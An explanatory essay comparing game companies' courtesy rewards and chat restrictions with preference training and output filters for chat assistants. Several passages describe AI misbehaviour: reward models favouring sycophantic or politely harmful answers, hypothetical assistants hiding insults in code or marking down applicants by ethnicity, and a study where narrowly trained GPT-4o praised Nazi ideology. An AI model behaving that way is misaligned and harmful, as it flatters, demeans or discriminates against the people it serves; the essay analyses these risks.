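# Rewarding courtesy or restricting abuse: what online game moderation can teach about harmful speech from chat assistants

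## The two approaches in games and in chat assistants

Online game moderation covers the rules, penalties and rewards that game companies use to stop players abusing one another. Companies that build chat assistants, programs such as ChatGPT that answer people in ordinary language, have a related problem because the program itself can produce insults, threats or demeaning remarks. Both kinds of company can reward courteous speech to encourage more of it, or restrict abusive speech so that less of it reaches people. Game companies have used both approaches on millions of people for more than a decade, and assistant developers may be able to learn from their record.

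Players and researchers usually call abusive conduct in games toxicity, but they don't agree on what the word covers. Kordyaka, Karaosmanoglu and Laato (2025), in *Defining toxicity in multiplayer online games*, analysed 32 articles and defined it as acts that other players perceive as disruptive and that the game does not require. Riot Games, the company behind the best-documented case of game moderation, calls the word "overly broad" in its current rules, the *Community Pact*, and tries to avoid it. In games the term also includes spiteful play, such as losing on purpose. A narrower sense works better for a comparison with chat assistants, limited to insults, slurs, threats, harassment and similar speech aimed at people.

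### A team game and its chat

Riot released League of Legends in 2009. Two teams of five play a match that lasts about half an hour. Each player controls one character and has to work with teammates to collect gold, take territory and finally destroy the other team's base. Matchmaking software pairs teams of similar strength, so a typical player loses about half the time. *Change is Hard* (Chen, Bisberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a median win rate of 50.55% in the most competitive mode. Anyone who leaves a match early faces a penalty.

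Teammates, often strangers, coordinate through a chat window and also use it to blame each other. One weak player can spoil a half-hour match for four teammates. *Can a Video Game Company Tame Toxic Behavior?*, a 2016 Scientific American reprint from the journal Nature, recounts how its reporter received a homophobic slur within a minute of joining his first match, after he was slow to pick a character.

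Competition and anonymity are the usual explanations for toxicity in online games, according to Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez (2025) in *How do the effects of toxicity in competitive online video games vary*. Psychologists also describe an online disinhibition effect, meaning that people feel less restraint online than face to face. *What constitutes victims of toxicity* distinguishes toxic disinhibition from the benign kind, in which people are helpful and kind to others. *Dark Participation in Games* adds that players learn abuse from the players around them, and are more willing to use it where the group accepts it and it goes unpunished.

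Abuse also spreads within a match. Morrier and colleagues studied voice chat in the shooting game Call of Duty, using 56 million records, each covering one player in one match. Players who quarrel in the same match may be reacting to the same event, so the researchers looked at what happened when someone met a player who had often used toxic language in earlier matches with other people. These encounters made players more likely to use toxic language themselves.

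According to Scientific American, Riot's researchers coded chat logs from thousands of games a day and found that about 1% of players were consistently toxic and produced only about 5% of the toxicity. Most of the rest came from ordinary players having a bad day. This finding shaped Riot's policy more than any other. Because banning every habitual offender would leave most of the abuse in place, Riot looked for ways to change how everyone else behaved.

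### Courtesy rewards and restrictions

A courtesy reward is a benefit, whether points, rank, items or praise, that a player receives for treating others well. In League's version, Honor, players honour one another after a match, and each honour adds to a score that moves the recipient up through a series of levels. The prizes at the top include a costume for one of the game's characters. Riot's product lead for behavioural systems, who writes as TimTamMonster, explained the scoring in *Updated Honor Rewards* around 2022. An honour from a stranger counts for more than one from a friend, which discourages friends from trading them. Consistent good conduct speeds a player's progress, while any abuse that Riot detects slows or reverses it. Riot keeps the exact formula secret so that players focus on their conduct instead of working out the easiest way to get the prize. Esports News UK reported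 that in 2025 Riot made level 3 the neutral standing and began updating each player's level based on recent behaviour.

A restriction is any limit on what someone can say. The simplest is the mute, which in Riot's shooting game VALORANT removes voice and text chat for 3 to 14 days, according to Riot Games' *Voice and Chat Restrictions*. A message quota is milder. In March 2013 Gameranx reported that League would give flagged players very few messages per game. Since October 2022, as Sacco (2022) described in *Toxic League of Legends players to be automatically muted in chat*, League's software has also detected the worst language as a player sends it, withheld the message and muted the sender. Suspensions go further and stop the offender from playing. In 2016, according to Scientific American, toxic behaviour in League could already earn a player a temporary or permanent ban. At the start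 of 2026, however, the policy in force punished severe chat abuse only with chat bans. Riot replaced it that March with bans from play, and conceded in its */dev* post on the change that it felt wrong to see players who had said awful things go straight into another match.

### From base model to assistant

A chat assistant starts as a base model, a language model trained to predict each next piece of a very large body of text, most of it from the web. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, says the model acquires the statistical distribution of human language, so patterns common in the text become common in its output. The web contains plenty of abuse, and a base model can continue a hostile forum thread with more hostility.

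A base model does not yet behave like an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

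Developers turn a base model into a chat assistant in stages. They first train it on example answers, which teach it the form of a reply. In the next stage, preference training, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how good an answer will seem to a human judge. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the reward model then scores new answers from the assistant, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the best-known form of preference training. In some versions, other models judge the answers. Lambert points out that the method works on whole answers and shows a model what to avoid as well as what to prefer.

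Further controls apply once the assistant is in use. The developer, or a business that builds on the model, places standing instructions before every conversation. A separate program, called an output filter, may check each answer and block or replace it before the user sees it. The assistant may decline a request, and the developer may cap the number of exchanges in one conversation. Refusals belong partly to both approaches, because a model learns to refuse mostly during training, but its refusals restrict the user.

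### What corresponds to what

| In a team game | In a chat assistant | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Honours from other players | Ratings of answers | A player decides whether honours are worth having; training changes the model directly |
| Mutes and blocked messages | Output filters | A muted player knows about it; a filter leaves the model as it was |
| Message quota | Turn limit on a conversation | A quota follows an offence; a turn limit usually applies to everyone in advance |

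In this comparison, the model is like the player, and the user is like a teammate who receives the player's speech and sometimes rates it. Users also abuse assistants, and companies suspend some of them for it, but that is ordinary moderation of people, and we don't need an analogy to understand it.

In 2013, Riot said its message quota was meant to "encourage active reform and shield players from toxicity", according to Gameranx. An output filter restricts a model much as the quota restricted players, but it can only shield users. The model is as likely to write the blocked answer again tomorrow, unless the developer collects such answers and trains on them.

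Games and chat assistants are more alike in how they reward good behaviour, and their rewards share a weakness. Players are supposed to honour courtesy, but TimTamMonster acknowledged that they sometimes honour skilful play instead. Lambert similarly notes that in preference training the reward model's score is at best a stand-in for what developers want, and that a model can be trained too hard on it. Both systems also include penalties. Honor levels fall after misconduct, and preference training pushes a model away from answers that raters liked less.

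### Four forms of displacement

Either approach may reduce harm or merely displace it, moving it from where it is measured to somewhere else. If a new mute policy removes 100 abusive messages a day from match chat but leads players to send 40 more abusive direct messages a day, it has prevented 60 and displaced 40. Anyone who counts only match chat will report a fall of 100.

Harm can move to another channel. Riot Games plans to extend its chat penalties to players who move their abuse from in-game chat to direct messages. An assistant would do something comparable if it kept its replies polite but put an insult in a comment in the code it was writing for the user.

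Abuse can also move to another account or platform. League of Legends players may own several accounts, and a suspended player can log in with a spare one, so Riot Games applies penalties across linked accounts and in serious cases bans the physical device. With chat assistants, harmful speech can move to another product, because a filter on a company's own app has no effect when a different business offers the same model without it.

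Polite abuse is harder to detect. Sarcasm and passive-aggressive remarks can hurt a teammate without using any banned words, and in 2016 Scientific American described detecting them as a major challenge for machine learning. The slur that greeted the magazine's reporter had spaces between some of its letters, perhaps as a cruder way to get past the vulgarity filter. A chat assistant might also do harm politely, for example by telling a woman in warm, considerate language that she would be happier in a supporting role than in the job she asked about.

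Finally, the harm can appear in another kind of task. A player who can no longer type insults can still ruin the match by dying on purpose to strengthen the enemy team. Riot's rules define and forbid this, but they contain no evidence that muted players turn to it. Similarly, an assistant could be courteous in conversation but mark down applicants from one ethnic group when an employer uses it to sort job applications.

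### The early dispute over transfer

Jeffrey Lin, the cognitive neuroscientist who led Riot's work on player behaviour, thought early on that the work would be useful outside games. In *More Science Behind Shaping Behaviors in Online Games*, the notice for a talk at Harvard, Lin (2015) argued that the first online communities had developed without consequences for behaviour, so users came to see racism and sexism as normal. He argued that psychology, machine learning and game design together could "reset and re-create online cultural norms". That September, he said in MIT Technology Review's *A Video-Game Algorithm to Solve Online Abuse* (2015) that any online forum faced the same challenges as League. By Riot's own count, most players it had penalised did not offend again.

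Justin Reich, an education researcher who had studied the project, was also hopeful. He concluded from the "bad day" finding that measures aimed only at hardened trolls would miss most of the problem anywhere online. In the 2016 article, he said the work was relevant to making the internet as a whole more civil.

Dmitri Williams, a social scientist who founded the analytics company Ninja Metrics, warned in the same article that games have very specific incentive structures. In ordinary life, he said, people behave well because they face the consequences of offending someone. A game company has to create consequences using things like rank and access to matches. Scientific American inferred that what works in League may be meaningless elsewhere.

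Neither side had tested the point. Riot counted repeat offences inside League but did not measure how the same people behaved on other sites, and Williams offered an argument without data. A decade later, Chen and colleagues, including Williams, followed 4,830 players across two Riot games with opposite incentives. League rewards players who specialise in a few styles of play, while Teamfight Tactics, a strategy game for eight individual competitors, rewards those who vary. The study found that players largely kept their habits. Those who varied their play in one game tended to do so in the other, and only elite players adapted somewhat to what each game rewarded.

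This gives Williams's caution some indirect support, because it suggests that incentives change behaviour less than designers hope. But the study measured playing style, not abuse, and its incentives were weak. In the researchers' statistical model, moving from one end of the flexibility scale to the other was associated with a win rate about one percentage point lower in League, which few players would notice, and three and a half points higher in Teamfight Tactics. If habits do carry over between games, courteous ones might too, which is roughly what Lin was counting on.

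The hopeful view is still current. *Trust, Play, and Platforms* (Bradshaw and Jackson, 2026) describes each online game as something like a laboratory for trust and safety problems, with lessons for governing the wider internet. It also notes two differences between games and social media. Players in a match experience abuse together and immediately, while a social media post can do its damage over hours or days, and dissatisfied players have far more alternatives than social media users do. The paper also cites the researchers Elizabeth Kilmer and Rachel Kowert, who call for more study of whether systems like Honor work.

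All of these writers were writing about people. A language model has no rank to protect and no costume to earn, so Williams's objection is stronger against any lesson that depends on what players want. It is weaker against lessons about raters, who can reward the wrong thing in an assistant's answer as easily as in a teammate's play.

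## What theory predicts about reward and restriction

Psychologists and criminologists have theories about how people respond to rewards and penalties. For language models, a formula gives the exact outcome of preference training under ideal conditions. Under that formula, a reward and a penalty can have the same effect, which is rarely true of people.

### Reinforcement and punishment

In behavioural psychology, reinforcement is any consequence that makes a behaviour more frequent, and punishment is any consequence that makes it less frequent. Because these definitions depend on effect rather than intention, a ban is reinforcement if the player enjoys the notoriety and abuses people more afterwards. Both reinforcement and punishment can work by adding something, such as an honour from a teammate, or by removing something, such as the ability to chat when a player is muted.

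Punishment shows a player what to stop doing but not what to do instead. Someone who types an insult at a teammate often wants something, such as help defending a tower. Behavioural therapists reinforce an alternative behaviour that gets the person the same thing by acceptable means, while making sure the old behaviour no longer works. In League of Legends, this would mean that a polite request brings both the help and an honour, while an insult brings neither. The game's Honor system only loosely follows this approach. The honour can arrive half an hour after the words that earned it, and because teammates sometimes give it for skilful play, the player can't easily tell what it was for.

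### When penalties deter

Deterrence theory, which goes back to Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, assumes that offenders weigh the consequences of their actions. It holds that a penalty deters more if it is certain, quick and severe. Suppose one moderation system catches one abusive message in ten and mutes the sender for 14 days, while another catches nine in ten and mutes the sender for one day. The expected penalty per abusive message is 1.4 days under the first system and 0.9 under the second, so the first would deter a perfectly calculating player more. But criminologists would generally expect the second to deter better, because people give little weight to penalties they will probably escape.

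The certainty and speed of punishment should matter even more in games if, as Riot found, most abuse comes from ordinary players having a bad day. A player whose character has just died because of a teammate's mistake is unlikely to be thinking about a mute that would come next week.

Restrictions can also work without deterring anyone. League's automatic filter blocks a slur before teammates see it, and a muted player cannot send another. Criminologists call this incapacitation. It works even if the player still wants to send abuse, but only for as long as the mute lasts.

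### Rewards that weaken motives, and fines that become prices

Some players are courteous because they want to be, and rewarding them for it may weaken that wish. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) pooled 128 studies of intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. The main measure was how much people kept up an activity when they were free to do something else. Rewards for taking part lowered it by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing by 0.36 and rewards for doing well by 0.28, which are small to moderate effects. Positive feedback, such as praise, raised it by 0.33. Tangible rewards tended to reduce motivation more in children than in college students.

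In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), the same three psychologists acknowledged that the finding had been highly controversial since it appeared in 1971. An earlier meta-analysis by Judy Cameron and David Pierce had concluded that the damage was minimal and of little consequence for schools. Deci and colleagues replied that this analysis was seriously flawed.

Riot's Honor system combines the two kinds of reward. A teammate's honour is close to praise, which ought to encourage courtesy. The costume at the top level is a tangible prize that players expect, the kind of reward that reduced motivation in the experiments. It might therefore make already courteous players less motivated to be courteous, though players who never cared about courtesy have no such motivation to lose.

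Penalties can weaken motives too. In *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks, then introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents more than ten minutes late. Over the next twelve weeks, more parents came late. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues summarise the explanation in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*: the fine worked as a price and turned the extra care into a commodity. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could now pay for the time.

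A fixed mute might have the same effect. If players know that abusing a teammate brings a three-day mute, some will decide that the abuse is worth it. Riot made the penalty harsher in March 2026 by moving from chat bans to bans from play, but a player can still see a short ban as a fair exchange for the abuse. A permanent ban is harder to see that way, because a player can't serve it and then offend again on the same account. This reasoning extrapolates from one field study of parents, and a mute, unlike a fine, also removes the means of offending.

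### Where prevented offences go

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) examined 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular offence harder to commit, such as better locks or lighting. These contained 574 observations of what happened to crime beyond the target. Displacement, a common objection to crime prevention, appeared in 26% of them. An example is a burglar who finds one door locked and tries the next house. In 27% of the observations, crime also fell in places or forms that the measure had not targeted, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Where crime did move, the amount displaced was usually smaller than the reduction at the target.

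According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, two reviewers looked for evidence "consistent with" either effect, and these counts are only a general guide.

Displacement is not the rule, partly because many offenders give up. The European Crime Prevention Network's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) explains that much crime depends on convenient places, such as an industrial area that empties after closing time. Without an easy target, many people do not look for another.

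An insult typed in anger may be similar, because the anger may pass before the player has found the teammate's profile and opened a direct message. Moderation could also produce a diffusion of benefits, since Morrier and colleagues found that meeting toxic players makes others more toxic, and every insult prevented leaves one fewer to copy. But a determined harasser can open another window on the same screen, which is easier than a burglar walking to another street. We should therefore expect little displacement from players who lose their temper and more from those who set out to hurt someone.

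### The formula for preference training

A language model gives every possible answer to a request some probability, and preference training changes those probabilities. Developers want answers with high rewards, but they also want the model to keep the fluency and variety it had before. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual compromise, which is to choose the probabilities that maximise

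average reward − β × drift

Drift here means the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, which has usually already been trained on example answers. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of log(new probability / old probability). The number β sets how heavily drift counts. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the starting model, even when drifting further would increase reward.

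A short argument gives the best solution. At the optimum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. This is true only if reward − β × log(new probability / old probability) is the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Z is the sum of old probability × exp(reward / β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 100%. Physicists have long known this as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers training language models largely rediscovered it.

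### A worked example

Suppose an assistant's answers to a difficult request are 90% helpful, 6% politely harmful and 4% abusive. A politely harmful answer might warmly advise a woman to settle for a supporting role. Let β be 0.5, and suppose raters score any polite answer 1 and any abusive answer 0.

The polite answers' old probabilities are multiplied by exp(1 / 0.5), or about 7.39, and the abusive answers' by exp(0), which is 1. This gives 6.65 for helpful answers, 0.443 for politely harmful ones and 0.04 for abusive ones, which sum to 7.133. Dividing each by this sum gives new probabilities of 93.2%, 6.2% and 0.6%.

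If the raters instead give polite answers 0 and abusive ones −1, the polite figures stay at 0.90 and 0.06, while the abusive one shrinks to 0.04 × exp(−2), or 0.0054. Dividing by the new total, 0.9654, again gives 93.2%, 6.2% and 0.6%. Rafailov and colleagues state the general rule that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a request leaves the optimum unchanged, so only the gap between the rewards matters. Using both +1 for courtesy and −1 for abuse would double the gap and reduce abuse to about 0.08%.

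| Method | Helpful | Politely harmful | Abusive | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| Reward of 1 for any polite answer | 93.2% | 6.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| The same, but 1.5 if politely harmful | 84.2% | 15.3% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Filter that draws a new answer | 93.75% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |
| Filter that substitutes a refusal | 90% | 6% | 0% | 4% |

When all polite answers earn the same reward, abusive answers become less likely, and the other answers gain that probability in proportion to what they already had. Helpful answers therefore remain 15 times as common as politely harmful ones. Politely harmful answers rise slightly, from 6% to 6.2% of all answers, but harmful answers of both kinds fall from 10% to 6.8%.

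The outcome is much worse if raters give the politely harmful answers a score of 1.5, perhaps because they sound kind. The multiplier for these answers is then exp(3), about 20.1, and they grow to 15.3% of all answers. Abuse still falls, to 0.5%. A developer who counted only insults would report a drop of almost 90%, although the share of harmful answers had risen from 10% to 15.8%.

Training harder makes this mistake worse. Halving β to 0.25 raises the share of politely harmful answers to 33%. With equal ratings, the same change would leave that share at about 6.2% and nearly eliminate abuse. So a developer can safely use a small β only if the ratings are right.

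The bonus of half a point is invented, but real reward models make errors of this kind. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that training increases a bad trait exactly when answers with that trait have a higher average exponential weight, exp(reward / β), than other answers. They then gave reward models questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer, with 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The test concerned sycophancy, not demeaning remarks, but in both cases a rater may find the worse answer more pleasant.

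Filters depend only on whether they recognise abuse, not on what raters like. A filter that discards abusive answers and draws again leaves the other two kinds in their old proportions, so polite harm again rises slightly. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the same result for an assistant that must never curse, where text with a curse gets probability zero and all other text keeps its relative probability. The formula approaches this outcome as the penalty for abuse grows without limit. Replacing abusive answers with a refusal avoids the rise in polite harm but leaves 4% of requests unanswered.

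Both rows in the table assume a perfect filter. A filter that missed a tenth of abusive answers would let through about 0.4%, not far below the 0.6% that remained after training. A filter that also blocked harmless answers would add over-refusal, which the example leaves out.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes an optimum that real training only approaches. Shapira and colleagues list their idealisations, including a reward model that has learned from unlimited data and a perfect optimisation procedure. Human ratings are also noisier than fixed scores of 1 or 1.5. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. Rewards also vary within each kind of answer, so under strong optimisation a few polite but harmful answers with extremely high scores could outweigh many mediocre ones.

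Rare abuse is particularly hard to reduce. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual algorithms directly lower an answer's probability only if the model produces that answer during training. In the example above, a batch of 100 answers from the starting model would almost always include some abuse. Once abuse had fallen to 0.6%, fewer than half of such batches would include any. The formula does not account for this, because it applies the penalty to every possible abusive answer, including those that never appear in training.

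Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the effect with DistilGPT2, a very small model, and a classifier that scored its output for toxicity. They had the model complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens (words or pieces of words), which let them calculate the total probability of a list of mostly swear words. Standard training reduced that probability quickly at first and then barely at all. Their method, which trains a second model to find low-reward answers so that training can make them less likely, kept reducing the probability with almost no loss of average reward. A two-token completion is far from a conversation, but rare failures add up with use, since an assistant that fails once in a million answers will fail about 1,000 times in a billion.

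Reward and penalty also stop being interchangeable. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems, some only by rewarding correct answers and others only by penalising wrong ones. They then allowed up to 256 attempts at each test problem. For one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reward alone improved the first attempt, but with more than eight attempts the rewarded model did worse than the untrained one, because it had narrowed to a few ways of solving each problem. Penalties alone improved the first attempt about as much and kept the variety of solutions. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports the same contrast in variety and concludes that training needs both correct and incorrect examples.

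A training step that rewards one correct answer lowers the probability of all the others, including correct ones that the model did not happen to produce. A step that penalises a wrong answer spreads the lost probability over the alternatives according to how likely they already were. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that when a few options dominate, most of the probability removed from one of them goes to the other dominant options. Penalising abuse from an assistant will therefore help if the likely alternatives are helpful, and will produce politely worded harm if they are not. The paper's experiments used problems with checkable answers, so they are weak evidence about courtesy.

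In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, a position paper without new experiments, Cheng (2026) draws a much broader conclusion from results like these. Cheng argues that a model can completely learn what people forbid because prohibitions form a finite list, while preferences depend on context in endless ways. This argument fits slurs better than harmful speech that is polite. Developers can list slurs, but whether career advice is demeaning depends on who is asking and why, and this same dependence on context makes preferences hard to learn. Cheng concedes that some goals, including an appropriate tone, may be hard to define through prohibitions.

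Developers also have to choose β, and every value has a drawback. Korbak and colleagues point out that without a penalty for drift, the optimum is to give all the probability to the highest-scoring text. Even with a perfect reward, the result would be a bad assistant, since it would repeat one ideal reply. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that variety kept falling in training without the penalty, while adding the penalty preserved some variety but lowered accuracy on the training tasks.

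### How players differ from models

Players can respond to a policy in ways the formula leaves out. They can leave for another game, take out their resentment on the next team, log in with a spare account, or copy an abusive teammate. A game company has to influence millions of players separately, whereas preference training changes the model itself, and a developer can release the changed model to every user at once.

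This removes much of the reason to apply the psychology of motivation to models. The formula contains only old probabilities, rewards and β, so there is no separate motive for a prize or a fine to weaken. Developers therefore need not avoid rewarding courtesy for fear that the model will become polite only for the reward. The real risk is that raters will reward the wrong behavior.

Deterrence theory partly applies to model training. A penalty has to be applied to abusive answers to have an effect, and the less likely those answers are to appear in training, the less often this happens. Certainty of punishment therefore matters for models as well as players, although a model does not need to fear a penalty for it to work.

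Displacement works differently in chat assistants than in people. A burglar can give up burglary, and an angry player can close the chat window. But a model's probabilities must add up to 100%, so when one answer becomes less likely, others must become more likely. This need not cause harm, because the probability may go to helpful answers or refusals. Still, we can learn little from a fall in abuse until we know what the model produces instead.

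The formula also treats each answer separately, while a real model uses the same internal numbers for all its answers. Training on one task can therefore change its behaviour on others. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that nobody had asked for. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% before. Some praised Nazi ideology or suggested having a husband killed. No similar effect appeared when users in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching. The researchers suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers explains the difference.

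Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable this is. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each test question was to the training examples in the model's internal representation before the harmful training began. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers after training, and the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. Models also learned much less general misbehaviour from bad advice rewritten as code.

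Both studies trained models to behave badly, so they don't show how far the effects of courtesy training would spread. If those effects followed the same pattern, they would mostly appear when requests resemble the training conversations. An assistant could then learn to be courteous in chat but behave much as before when an employer asked it to sort job applications.

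## Company figures on rewarding courtesy

Riot introduced Honor to League of Legends in October 2012, and Blizzard Entertainment added a similar system, called endorsements, to its team shooting game Overwatch in June 2018. Both companies reported large falls in abuse within weeks. The rewards may well have caused part of the improvement, but we can't tell how much from the published figures.

### How Honor worked in 2012

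After a match, players could honour teammates as Friendly, Helpful or good at Teamwork, and members of the other team as an Honorable Opponent. Each player had a limited supply of honours and earned more by playing, according to The Mary Sue's *So Far, So Good*.

Straight after the match, a pop-up showed the recipient, for example, that two teammates had found them friendly. In Psychology of Games' *Modifying Player Behavior in League of Legends With Honor*, Jeffrey Lin explained that research on learning had persuaded his team to make the feedback fast and specific. The pop-up didn't include the givers' names. Surrender at 20 (2012), a League fan site, reported that Riot left them out partly to stop players trading honours.

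At first, players received almost nothing for being honoured. Their profiles showed their totals, and those who received honours consistently got a badge, which about 1% of players had after roughly the first week. According to the League of Legends Wiki, the top 10% in each category also received an icon. Petitte reported in *League of Legends Honor system promotes positive reinforcement* that Lin wanted to avoid "extrinsic, tangible" rewards. This fits Deci and colleagues' finding that prizes can weaken motivation.

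Players gradually lost standing if they stopped receiving Honor, because Riot did not want people to behave well just long enough to get a badge. They lost all of it at once if they were banned by the Tribunal, a system in which players voted on reported cases.

Many players expected friends to trade honours, and Riot had nearly half a dozen PhDs and statisticians work on the problem. Their software caught one player whom others had reported in every match since the launch but honoured in nearly all of them. Riot said that 0.63% of players had actively tried to trade honours, and reset their Honor to zero. The cheating that Riot could detect was therefore rare, at least in the first days.

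### Riot's first figures

Lin posted results a little over a week after the launch, and Moobeat (2012) reproduced the post in full in *Initial Honor Results*. The results covered solo queue, where players join without a prearranged team, and compared normal matches with ranked ones, which count towards a player's competitive standing.

| Reports for | Normal matches | Ranked matches |
|---|---|---|
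| Negative attitude | −29% | −11% |
| Offensive language | −35% | −20% |
| Verbal abuse | −41% | −17% |

The falls were much smaller in ranked matches. Lin said the following April that players also gave fewer honours there, so the pattern is what we would expect if Honor caused the falls. But ranked matches are more tense, which could make players both less willing to praise each other and harder to calm down.

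A bigger problem is that Riot counted reports of abuse rather than abuse itself. Suppose 100 matches in every 1,000 contain abuse, and players report it in 50 of them. If they later report it in only 30, the company will record a 40% fall even though there is as much abuse as before.

Honor could have had this effect directly. Under its rules, a player could honour or report the same person after a match, but not both. If someone was rude but won the match for the team, a teammate who might once have reported them could now honour them instead. Nobody knows how often this happened. The rule probably mattered less for serious abuse, since few people would want to honour someone who had just threatened them.

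The figures also came from the period when Honor was newest. In April 2013, *More on Freljord Lore and Lyte talks Honor System* (Moobeat, 2013) quoted Lin's answer to players who thought Honor was losing its effect. Lin wrote that use of every new feature spikes and that "launch behavior isn't normal behavior". Players had at first given out honours "like candy". Six months later, players who behaved well still received one in about every other match, which Lin considered decently healthy. This shows that people were still using Honor, but not whether the fall in reports had lasted.

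### How Overwatch's endorsements work

Blizzard began with a finding much like Riot's. Fewer than 1% of Overwatch players were consistently disruptive, which the company defined as having more than two penalties, but enough others had at least one penalty to make prevention worthwhile. Natasha Miller, a Blizzard research scientist, described the work at the Game Developers Conference in March 2019. GameRevolution's *GDC 2019* (2019) gives the fullest account of her talk.

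After a match, players could endorse teammates for calling shots (telling the team what to do), for being a good teammate or for sportsmanship. They could endorse opponents only for sportsmanship. Endorsements raised a player's level, which everyone could see on the player's portrait and profile. Blizzard also occasionally gave players with good levels one or two loot boxes, which contained random items. Miller's team hoped players would care more about the recognition than the boxes.

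A player's endorsement level dropped if they stopped receiving new endorsements, at a rate Blizzard kept secret. This relied on loss aversion, people's tendency to mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. Players could earn back a lost level, so they still had a reason to behave after a bad week.

Blizzard added endorsements and a tool called Looking for Group to Overwatch on June 26, 2018, according to Dot Esports' *There's now less abusive chat in Overwatch thanks to new social features*. The tool let players assemble a team in advance and choose the roles, communication style and endorsement level they wanted. The reward came with a mild form of exclusion, because a player whose level fell could lose access to some groups as well as loot boxes, as Kotaku Australia's *Blizzard Says Overwatch Toxicity Is Down 40 Per Cent* points out.

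### From 26% to 40%

Less than a month after the launch, Overwatch's director, Jeff Kaplan, posted figures that Blizzard Watch quoted in *Endorsements and LFG are bringing down player toxicity in Overwatch* (2018). The share of competitive matches containing abusive chat had fallen by 26.4% in the Americas and 16.4% in Korea. The share of each day's players who were abusive had fallen by 28.8% in the Americas and 21.6% in Korea. When players asked about Europe, Kaplan replied that not all the statistics were in yet.

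These measures are better than Riot's because they cover abusive chat and abusive players instead of complaints. But Kaplan's post did not explain how Blizzard identified abuse or how common it was to begin with. A fall of 26.4% could mean that abusive chat went from 20% of matches to 14.7%, or from 2% to 1.5%, which would be a much smaller improvement for the average player.

At the 2019 conference, Miller said that matches with disruptive behaviour had fallen by 40% since the game introduced endorsements. PC Gamer's *Overwatch's endorsement system has cut disruptive behavior by 40 percent* took this to mean that behaviour had kept improving since July. The two figures don't show this, because Kaplan's earlier figure covered abusive chat in competitive matches in two regions, while Miller spoke of disruptive behaviour in general and gave no regional breakdown.

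It is unclear what Blizzard counted to arrive at a 40% reduction. Byrne (2019), in *Blizzard says positive play systems have reduced toxicity in Overwatch by 40%*, wrote that the figure came from the number of reports per match. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Overwatch says its bad behaviour is down by 40%* objected that, if so, players might have stopped reporting, since many believed reporting achieved nothing.

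GameRevolution's account of the talk makes that unlikely. Reports of disruptive behaviour had risen by 130%, and players' trust in the reporting system had risen by 126%, according to Blizzard's surveys. Miller explained the increase in reports by saying that people are more willing to use a system they trust.

But the rise in reports is also hard to reconcile with the 40% fall in disruptive matches if Blizzard measured that fall by counting reports. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 matches used to be disruptive and each drew one report. After the changes, there would be 60 disruptive matches and 230 reports, or nearly four per match. This could happen if several players now report the same offender. Blizzard may therefore have measured disruption another way, such as by reviewing chat itself, or the two figures may cover different periods.

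Blizzard also asked players whether endorsements had reduced bad behaviour, and most said they had. Players could judge whether their matches had become more pleasant, but they couldn't tell whether this was due to endorsements or to Blizzard's other changes.

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

A before-and-after comparison shows that something changed around the time a company introduced a feature. To learn whether the feature caused the change, we also need to know what would have happened without it.

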